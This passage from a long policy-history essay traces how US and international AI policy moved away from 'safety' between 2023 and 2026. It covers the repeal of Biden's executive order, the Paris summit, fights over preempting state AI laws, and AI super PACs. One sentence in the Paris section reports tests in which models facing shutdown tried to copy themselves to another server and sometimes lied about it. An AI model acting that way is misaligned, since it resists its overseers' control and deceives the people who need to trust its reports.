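Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that had published a coalition letter against SB 1047, called the Republican platform "an unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt "to go at it alone on AI policy through a massive executive order", according to the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. In a statement published by Defense One, he said the order "quickly politicized this issue" and stopped the progress both parties had been making towards a law.

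Part of his complaint is legal. Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to encourage production, but Biden used it to demand reports on software. In March 2024 Thierer testified at a House hearing on "White House Overreach on AI" that the order stretched the president's power "well beyond statutory limits". Some technology companies and Republicans were also trying to stop Biden from using the act this way.

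Thierer's explanation fits the dates much better than the pause letter does. Trump took up AI as a campaign issue about eight months after the letter, but only about a month after the order. Thierer's account also helps explain why a set of fairly popular measures became a partisan target. Divyansh Kaushik, the Washington consultant, thought many people would agree with the order if they read the details, since it mostly gathered information. But few Republican politicians had a reason to do so once the order carried Biden's name.

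But Thierer probably overstates what Biden interrupted. Two Republican senators helped to write the Senate's AI roadmap in May 2024, more than six months after the order, so the parties had not stopped working together. The ambitious proposal of 2023, a licensing law, already faced opposition from companies such as IBM and Meta for reasons unrelated to presidential power. NetChoice's complaints about small businesses and China would have applied just as well to an act of Congress. Trump objected to censorship and left-wing ideas, not to Biden going around Congress, and he issued his own executive order three days after cancelling Biden's.

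Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's early work on AI and civil rights, thought Trump cared less about privacy, civil rights and safety. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, noted that Biden's order had built on themes from Trump's first term, including those in Trump's own AI orders. If so, the two administrations disagreed less about AI than their language suggests, and party rivalry may explain much of the remaining apparent disagreement.

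Thierer could still be describing an indirect effect of the pause calls, if public alarm made Biden hurry. He wrote in an analysis for the R Street Institute that Biden had "pushed too far, too fast" and that Biden's whole approach was "fundamentally fear-based". But the fears he quotes come from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Nelson's team was drafting before ChatGPT came out. Those fears are older than the pause letter and have little to do with extinction. They concern systems that are unsafe or biased, or that deny people services they need.

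### What survived

Cancelling the order changed less than either side implied. Agencies had already finished most of the reports and guidelines, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that had lobbied for Musk, expected most of these to survive. Before the election, a source at a technology trade association had predicted that, apart from the reporting duty, the effect of a repeal would "likely be inconsequential". Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI and an admirer of the new administration, said he strongly agreed with parts of Biden's order and declined to name a part that had done harm.

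The repeal ended the requirement that developers of frontier AI share safety test results with the government, as MacKenzie explained in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*. Most of the leading companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share such information voluntarily, so the immediate loss was smaller than it looked, but they could drop that promise at any time.

Revoking the order did not close the AI Safety Institute either, because Biden had not listed it in the text, as the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order* noted. The Commerce Department had set up the institute after Biden issued the order, to test advanced models. Thierer expected it to be harder to get rid of than the rest, because some people in Congress and in industry wanted such a body to coordinate standards and deal with its counterparts abroad.

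In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, which was close to what Trump had said in Iowa. By then the administration preferred to avoid the word "safety", and AI safety advocates could fairly see that as hostility towards them. But Lutnick kept the center's job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and in 2026 Trump signed an order on testing frontier models before their release.

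## The Paris AI Action Summit

The French organizers of the Paris AI Action Summit had dropped the word "safety" from its name by July 2024, more than three months before Trump's election. Many people remember the summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, as the moment when governments turned away from AI safety, and some credit or blame Vice President J.D. Vance, who told world leaders there that he had not come to talk about the subject. French officials had also explained in writing why they disliked the warnings of 2023, which Trump's team did not do when it revoked Biden's executive order on AI three weeks before the summit.

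### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused on frontier AI, above all the danger that people would misuse it or lose control of it. A handful of companies agreed to give governments early access to their models for testing.

South Korea hosted a smaller, mostly online meeting in May 2024. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) points out that the Koreans had already taken "safety" out of the title and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Yet in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish, before the Paris summit, the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level. This was the most demanding promise of the series and the closest any of the summits came to a pause, although each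 company would set its own limit and nobody could enforce the promise.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Agenda | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| Company promises on safety | Early access for government testers | Risk limits and published safety plans | None new |
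| Signatories of the main declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China | 10 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK | About 60 countries and organizations, including China and India but not the US or the UK |

French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi brought together more than 1,000 people in Paris, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). Safety fell under trust, one of the summit's five themes, and the program did not mention that AI might escape human control.

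The organizers announced a foundation to build public databases and open-source tools, and a coalition to reduce AI's environmental impact, rather than new safety promises. Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the foreign affairs committee of France's lower house, put the foundation's budget at €2.5 billion over five years (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). *France's AI Action Summit*, by analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted "action" as getting people to adopt AI.

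### When and why France changed the name

Anne Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI, organized the summit as Macron's special envoy. She had just co-chaired the French government's Artificial Intelligence Commission with the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission's report, *AI* (2024), published in March 2024, contains a plan for the summit. The commission wanted France to use the summit to found a World AI Organization that could set binding standards. It also suggested four subjects for cooperation: AI for the common good, open innovation, the future of work, and safe and secure AI systems. With small changes, these and global governance became the summit's five themes. The wider agenda was therefore written eight months before Trump's election.

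By 19 July 2024 Bouverot was using the new name. In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), she said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so stops people "from being on the front foot". She also wanted to show, after two summits, that governments were "not just meeting to meet". She thought companies had made enough voluntary commitments and that public standards should replace promises nobody checks. She said that talk of frontier models meant little to most citizens, who would care more about how AI could help detect cancer.

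In the same interview she said that nobody knew who would win the American election, so she was not rewriting the program for Trump. A few days before the summit, a French deputy suggested that the phrase "efficient AI" in a session title might echo Elon Musk's new government efficiency department. Bouverot replied that the organizers had chosen the titles long before and that the wording was not political.

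Bouverot's commission was mainly worried that France would be left behind. It calculated that the United States invested 20 times as much in AI as France, or three to four times as much after adjusting for the size of their economies, and it asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years. Bouverot told the deputies that she wanted to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She described a "third way" between the Americans and the Chinese, built on smaller, open-source models for particular uses.

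Mistral, a Paris startup founded in 2023 by former employees of American AI companies, best fits this description. Along with the French government, it lobbied for lighter rules on powerful models in the EU's AI Act. Pouget thought the French had almost stopped the whole law from passing.

French officials also suspected the Americans' motives. According to Pouget, the commission suggested that others were using talk of extreme risks to justify barriers that would protect the dominant companies, most of them American. It singled out a provision in Biden's executive order that made American cloud providers report foreigners who trained powerful models on their machines. The commission saw this as an attempt to slow down foreign AI and make economic espionage easier, though the order also required American developers to report. This is Andreessen's "bootleggers" argument applied to countries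 instead of companies, and it was a reaction to an American rule rather than to a petition.

### What safety researchers objected to

Before the summit, Tech Policy Press reported that the renaming worried people who work on AI safety. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had helped with the 2023 pause letter, said it looked like a way to tell companies that France would put no obligations on them. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, thought the French were turning the summit into a trade fair for their own industry.

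Yoshua Bengio objected less to the agenda and supported its aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. But he argued that losing control of AI would be so serious that governments should take precautions before scientists agree on how likely it is. He had just led the first full International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries backed. Researchers could also cite new experiments from December 2024, in which the testing company Apollo Research put leading models in a fictional situation where they faced being shut down. Some models tried to copy themselves to another server and sometimes lied about it afterwards.

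Bouverot answered that there was "no evidence of that risk today" and that the British had met during "a bit of a science fiction moment". She said the organizers could not solve everything and would work from whatever scientific consensus existed. Her point about evidence missed the objection, because Russell and Bengio were mostly worried about systems that did not exist yet. Her own commission had recommended that France learn to evaluate the most advanced models to anticipate new risks. In an article published three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) listed loss of control among the concerns that AI raises. She seems to have seen the danger as one concern among many and objected to making it the main subject.

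Other researchers were pleased. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who had attended the Bletchley summit, thought that summit's focus on existential risk was "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said talk of existential risk had drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little to act on. Like the critics of Open Philanthropy's network in Washington, these researchers wanted governments to deal with the harms AI was already doing, so they helped to discredit the safety agenda without asking for less regulation or joining the campaign against it.

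### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on 11 February, on his first foreign trip as vice president. According to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), the administration's priorities were to keep American AI the best in the world, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI, and ensure that workers benefited from it.

US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he would talk about opportunity instead. He later said that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), and that winning it would take building, from power plants to chip factories. He acknowledged that safety concerns would not simply go away. Near the end, he compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which was dangerous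 in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones.

He was more pointed about established companies, saying that when a very large firm asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the firm. He had made the same complaint in the Senate the previous July. In Paris he also said that restricting AI's development now would unfairly help those firms and paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations. This was the closest he came to answering the pause campaigners, and he mentioned neither them nor extinction.

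The two regulations Vance attacked by name were the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and the EU's privacy law. Neither has anything to do with frontier AI, and both are older than the pause letter. He called some content moderation "authoritarian censorship", according to Deseret News (2025), and warned foreign governments against tightening the rules on American companies. His main grievance seems to have been the treatment of American social media companies, so he would probably have given much the same speech if nobody had called for a pause.

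Vance alluded to China without naming it, mainly to discourage allies from buying its cheap technology. The American Bazaar quoted him as saying that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their militaries and spy on people. He warned that countries that did business with such regimes would end up under their control. The older argument that regulation would let China get ahead was only in the background.

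The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* credited Vance with refocusing the world's discussion. For the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as a safety problem. Both credited Vance with a shift that the French had decided on the year before. According to the University of Arizona, Vance endorsed his host's emphasis on opportunity. He was much blunter than Bouverot, and unlike her he had no interest in global standards.

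### The money and the declaration

Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI over the coming years, much of it for data centers. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian firm Brookfield made some of the largest pledges. Macron presented the total as France's equivalent of Stargate, the private American project Trump had announced in January with a plan to spend $500 billion over four years. France generates most of its electricity from nuclear power, and Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported Macron's remark that where Americans "drill, baby, drill", the French would "plug, baby, plug". He also promised that Europe would simplify its rules. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, added a plan to mobilize €200 billion across the EU.

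The final declaration called for AI that is inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. The American government gave no detailed public reason, but words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable" were part of the agenda that Trump was removing from federal policy, and Vance's team disliked international rules.

Britain's reason for not signing was nearly the opposite of the American one. A government spokesman said that the text did not give enough practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. He denied that Britain was following the American lead. Few people found the denial wholly convincing, since Britain was eager for good relations with Trump. But if the government had wanted less attention to danger, it would have had no reason to complain that the text neglected it.

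### Two European retreats in the same week

On the day Vance spoke, the European Commission adopted a work program that dropped the AI liability directive it had proposed in September 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. The Commission said it dropped the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement among the member states and the European Parliament. Officials cannot have drawn up the program in response to the speech, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Europe was cutting rules to become more competitive, not because of American pressure.

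Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on the dangers that had alarmed the pause campaigners and gave up subjects that Trump's allies called "woke". The change looks like a concession to Washington, where "safety" had become a suspect word, but if it was part of a backlash, the pause campaigners were not the target.

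### Draghi and DeepSeek

People often attribute the mood in Paris to two events, though both came too late to explain the summit's name. One was a report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission and published in September 2024. It warned that Europe was falling behind the United States, especially in technology, and needed roughly €800 billion more investment every year. It also criticized the burden of the EU's overlapping digital rules, including the AI Act. French legislators cited its finding that about 80 percent of the technology Europeans use comes from abroad (Assemblée nationale, 2025). Draghi gave politicians who wanted to cut rules a respectable justification, and he probably did more than anyone in Paris to prepare the way for the retreat on liability.

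DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 nearly matched OpenAI's best public model, apparently at a far lower cost, and anyone could download it. Share prices of American technology companies fell sharply a week later. Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry, Italy blocked the company's chatbot, and members of Congress tried to restrict its use.

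For France, DeepSeek was partly good news. Bouverot told the deputies that it had shown how open-source development could give newcomers a cheaper and more agile way to compete, though she disliked its slanted answers on political questions. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the foreign ministry speaking for himself, replied that the model was not fully open, since the company had not published all its data. Google's representative thought DeepSeek had probably understated its costs. DeepSeek reinforced the American government's desire to stay ahead of China and the French government's hope that a smaller country could still catch up.

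Rob Reich, a political scientist who attended the summit week, told Stanford HAI that three causes had combined to shift attention from risk to opportunity. The first he named was France's ambition to prove that Europe could do more than regulate Californian companies. The timing supports his account, because France had planned the shift before Vance or DeepSeek could have influenced it, though both made it more dramatic.

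### The pause letter in the French report

Parliamentary records give clear evidence that French officials were tired of alarm about AI. At a hearing in March 2024, Senator Stéphane Piednoir said the public needed less science fiction and more action (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). He was complaining about both fears of mass unemployment and hopes of miraculous growth. In a summary the Sénat published late that year, parliament's technology office described AI as a source of both irrational anxieties and inflated expectations.

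The first part of the commission's report is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", and one section asks whether people should be afraid. The commissioners answered no, but advised vigilance. They recalled that in the spring of 2023 a group of experts and celebrities had signed a declaration that "caused quite a stir" by warning of human extinction. This describes the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, but the footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The commissioners had conflated the two, though only the letter asked for a pause. This may be only a slip, but it shows how easily people can be associated with a radical demand they never made, which is what critics of the pause campaign fear.

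The commissioners then cited a poll in which 68 percent of French people, 74 percent of Americans and 79 percent of Chinese wanted a pause in AI development. They treated this as the sort of fear every new technology arouses, and compared it to the old belief that the speed of trains would blind passengers. They wrote that existential threats were hypothetical and "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". Critics replied in *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report* that the commission had dismissed the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks in two sentences.

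The summit's planners knew of the pause letter and cited it as an example of the fear they wanted to calm. It is unclear whether the letter changed their plans, since they had strong economic reasons for the same agenda and France had been promoting openness in AI since 2018. They also asked for a world body with binding standards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm had turned them against regulation. The summit did not create that body, and the commission's economic proposals did much better than its regulatory ones.

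The warnings may have mattered more indirectly. The commission complained that talk of existential risk had prevailed at the British summit at Bletchley, and Bouverot said France had offered to host the next one because Britain had held the first. If the public alarm of 2023 helped bring about the Bletchley summit, it also helped create the Paris summit, which France then redirected. In that case, the safety campaigners would have won a place on the international agenda and then lost it, without making anyone more hostile to regulation.

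They also engaged with the summit. In November 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) sent the French organizers its recommendations and promised to be as involved as it had been in the earlier summits. It mentioned its recent grants for research on reducing the concentration of power in the AI industry, one of the French commission's main worries.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its organizers made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes, alongside others such as skills, science, and access to computing power for poorer countries. In March 2024, the Indian government had told companies to get permission before deploying certain AI models, but it quickly backed down when the industry protested.

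## Attempts to override state AI laws, and the super PACs

By 2025 state legislatures were writing most of the new AI rules in the United States, because Congress had passed almost none. That May, House Republicans tried to stop them by adding a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters and critics both called the clause a moratorium, which can mislead because it would have paused state regulation, not AI development. Federal action that overrides or blocks state laws is called preemption.

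The state-law moratorium mattered much more to the industry than the revocation of Biden's order. The order had required a few companies to report on models that hardly anyone had built yet. The moratorium would have covered hiring software, chatbots and nearly everything else, and Congress had no rules to replace the state laws. If the pause calls drove people to fight AI regulation, their influence should be visible in the push for the moratorium.

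### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed something similar in May 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. He wanted a "learning period" in which Congress would hold off most new AI rules, including state rules. A year later Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing, and Sam Altman told him it would be hard to comply with "50 different sets of regulation". Supporters also argued that differing state laws would slow American companies in competing with China, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

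The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no.

In the Senate, Cruz's committee made the ban a condition for federal money, partly because provisions in a budget bill must concern the budget. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of new subsidies for broadband and AI infrastructure. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the new money at $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a later draft put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk.

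Opponents of the clause had little else in common. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress all opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side. More than 200 state legislators from both parties signed a letter against it, and Steve Bannon campaigned against it on his *War Room* show. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress, including Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

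AI safety advocates opposed the clause too, but the Republicans who mattered most gave other reasons. According to The Markup (2025), they feared that it would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. Marsha Blackburn was also concerned about country musicians. Her state, Tennessee, had recently passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice.

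Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise over the last weekend in June. It cut the period to five years and exempted laws on child safety and artists' voices, but only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the clause. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1, after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill anyway, cast the only vote against it.

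The moratorium was less unpopular than that count suggests, since even Cruz voted to delete it once he had lost. Hours earlier, it had looked as though it might survive. Cruz blamed the defeat on China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" that wanted states to require "woke AI". Although he named a wide range of opponents, he did not mention the Republican governors or anyone who had warned about extinction or asked for a pause. The Republican platform had made the same complaint about Biden's order a year before.

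### What the 1,000 state bills were about

Advocates of preemption relied heavily on the statistic that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in a single year. The figure is correct. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 bills in 2025, of which 144 became law (*How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*). But few of these bills would have made much difference to a company training a large model.

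During the fight over the moratorium, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills"* (2025) that about 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI. Roughly 90 percent of the rest imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. He would have been surprised if more than about 40 a year mattered for frontier AI, and most of those would never become law.

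Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, was on the other side of the argument but reached a similar view. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* he called the figure accurate but in need of "some nuance", and he thought only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

The best breakdown by subject is *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies privacy law. It covers 210 bills that could affect private companies, leaving out those that mentioned AI only in passing or merely updated criminal codes. The table converts its percentages for each subject into numbers of bills. The percentages fit a total of 239 rather than 210, presumably because some bills count under two headings. The report excludes most deepfake bills,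 so the deepfake figure comes from MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*.

| Subject | State bills introduced in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 301 |
| Automated decisions and other "high-risk" uses | 28 |
| Generative AI | 26 |
| Hiring and employment | 23 |
| Health | 21 |
| AI safety | 13 |
| Chatbots | 9 |
| Frontier or foundation models | 7 |

Even if all 13 safety bills were about the most advanced models, frontier AI would account for 20 of the 239 entries, or about 8 percent. The share was smaller among the 144 bills that became law. Sixty-seven of them concerned deepfakes, and MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* identified only two AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

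So most of the "1,000 bills" had nothing to do with the people who wanted to pause AI. Legislators were dealing with deepfake pornography, biased hiring software and chatbots that talk to children, and they would have done so even if nobody had ever warned about extinction.

But the few serious bills may have worried the industry more than the hundreds of minor ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced much of the argument over state rules for frontier AI to SB 1047, which some of the pause campaigners supported. Gluck and colleagues found that industry and free-market groups were also fighting broad laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which aims to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Critics compared such laws to the EU's AI Act. The opposition to both kinds of bill supports the explanation that regulation itself provoked the backlash.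 Only SB 1047 leaves room for an indirect contribution from the pause calls, and its supporters had other reasons for writing it.

### The Action Plan, and Sacks against Anthropic

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published the AI Action Plan that Trump had requested in January. It contained a milder version of what the Senate had rejected. Agencies were to avoid sending AI funding to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but without interfering with prudent state laws. Most of the plan was about data centers, exports and federal use of AI. It also called for research into how AI models work and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. Safety advocates welcomed both measures, and their inclusion makes it unlikely that the administration was trying to punish those advocates.

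The administration's best-known attack on them came on 14 October, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to an essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic. Clark had admitted to being deeply afraid of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and said it was principally responsible for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that was hurting startups.

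This is a rare case of a powerful official reacting openly to an expression of alarm, and the alarm came from Clark, who had himself warned safety advocates in 2024 about provoking a counterreaction. But Clark had not asked for a pause, and Sacks's underlying complaint was about state laws.

The complaint doesn't fit the facts very well. Anthropic is very unlikely to have been behind hundreds of deepfake bills. Of the few frontier bills, it asked for changes to SB 1047 before giving it lukewarm approval, and it endorsed SB 53. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it exempts nearly every startup and would be a poor way to crush them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that the company would prefer a single national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one.

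Sacks had a better point about Anthropic's influence in general. The company had publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, and it sells safety as part of its brand, so it gains when officials take the dangers seriously. Its concern could still be sincere, but this helps explain why the White House saw a competitive strategy in what Anthropic considered a public duty.

The Future of Life Institute published its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence on 22 October, eight days after Sacks made the charge, so it cannot have prompted him. Republicans had also tried to block state laws five months before the statement. At most, the statement could have added to the pressure for the next attempt.

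### The defense bill and the December order

That attempt began in November, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the defense bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, it attracts proposals that cannot pass alone. Trump urged the leaders on and complained on social media that the states were overregulating AI. Many of the same Republicans objected again, and early in December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for preemption.

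Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order giving the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose part of their remaining broadband money, and agencies were to consider denying them other grants unless they agreed not to enforce the laws. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to look for ways to override state rules with federal ones. Trump's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers, and the states' own use of AI.

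In the order, Trump complained that state laws form a patchwork of 50 regimes that is especially hard on startups, make companies build "ideological bias" into models, and reach beyond the states' own borders. His only example was Colorado's law, whose ban on "algorithmic discrimination" he said might force a model to give false answers to avoid treating protected groups differently. He also wanted to win the AI race with America's "adversaries". He did not mention extinction, a pause, or the superintelligence statement, which had come out seven weeks earlier.

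An earlier draft of the order, leaked in November, came closer to showing a backlash against safety advocates. The drafters attacked California's SB 53 as a burdensome law based on mere speculation that AI might be catastrophic, and they echoed Sacks on regulatory capture through fear. So somebody in the White House was annoyed by the safety advocates. But the passage concerned a law that had already been enacted, and the final order omitted it. Trump's lawyers or advisers evidently thought that arguments about bias and startups would be more persuasive to the public.

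Bannon was alarmed about AI and also supported state laws on it. He fought the state-law moratorium in the summer, signed the superintelligence statement in the autumn, and kept opposing preemption afterwards.

### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order; only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can do that. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made this objection to every step the administration took, and that by late November 2026 none of the main federal attempts to override state laws had become a statute.

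The pressure still had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state rewrote the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Butler's group complained that the new version, which relies mainly on notices to consumers, dropped many safety and testing requirements. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Butler's group replied that the FTC has no such power.

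In the same month, xAI sued Minnesota over the country's first ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people (ABC News, *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*, 2026). By August the Justice Department had filed in support of xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). These laws deal with discrimination and fake nudes, and if officials had mainly wanted revenge on people who fear superintelligence, they would have started with SB 53.

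In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had called licensing "the wrong path", and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws on AI development for three years. The law firm Goodwin (2026) described the draft as a national version of the rules for frontier models that several states were already adopting. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

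Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate chatbots for children, hiring software and most other uses of AI. So the preemption Congress is now considering would mainly affect the frontier AI laws that safety advocates had fought for, although a federal law on the same subjects would replace them. In November Trahan proposed making the bill a "floor", which would let stricter state laws stand.

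Anthropic has also proposed preemption. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, with a clause that would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that the clause's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A year earlier Sacks had blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation, and Amodei had replied that Anthropic wanted one national standard. The draft was more consistent with Amodei's reply.

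Meanwhile, states were introducing more AI bills than ever. Goodwin counted over 1,500 under consideration in 2026, so the threat of losing federal money had not deterred many legislators.

### The money

The industry also tried to change who sits in Congress and the state legislatures, mainly through super PACs. Cryptocurrency companies had shown how to use them. In 2024 their super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars to punish critics and reward friends in both parties, and it took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat.

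| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Joe Lonsdale | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | $125 million raised by early 2026 |
| Meta's committees | Meta | State politicians who are friendly to AI | $65 million |
| Innovation Council Action | Allies of President Trump | Support for the president's AI policy | Plans for at least $100 million |
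| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others | Stronger safeguards | $20 million from Anthropic, $1 million from Amodei |

Leading the Future began in August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Lonsdale, the investor who had written admiringly about e/acc's founder, co-founded the data company Palantir. Leading the Future has one arm for each party, and some of its organizers had worked on Fairshake's campaign.

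When the group launched, its leaders told The Wall Street Journal that a vast force was trying to slow AI deployment and create a patchwork of regulation. This is the closest any of these groups came to blaming people who want to slow AI, and it is decent evidence that the donors had them in mind. But the leaders made both complaints together, and the group's actual demand was about the patchwork. Its biggest donors also had a long record of opposing AI rules. In December 2023, Horowitz had promised to fund friendly candidates, and Fairshake's success gave him and others a plan to copy. The timing suggests that the moratorium's defeat persuaded the donors they needed more allies in Congress.

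Meta focused on the states, funding several committees, including one for Republicans in Texas, one for Democrats in Illinois and one for California. It had fought state rules on social media for years, including rules to protect children, so it had reason to care about state legislatures whether or not legislators worried about superintelligence.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future, a few months after that group was formed. Anthropic gave its $20 million to an associated nonprofit. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The Associated Press nevertheless described the groups that campaigned for Public First's favored candidates as partly funded by Anthropic. Even with the restriction, the gift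 could free other money for elections.

Most of the advertisements on both sides had little to do with AI. They praised or attacked candidates over immigration, health care or loyalty to Trump, because voters cared about those subjects. The super PACs used these issues to send politicians a message about AI, which mostly did not move voters at the time. In one exception, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". The group's candidate, Senator Roger Marshall, lost his seat.

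### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

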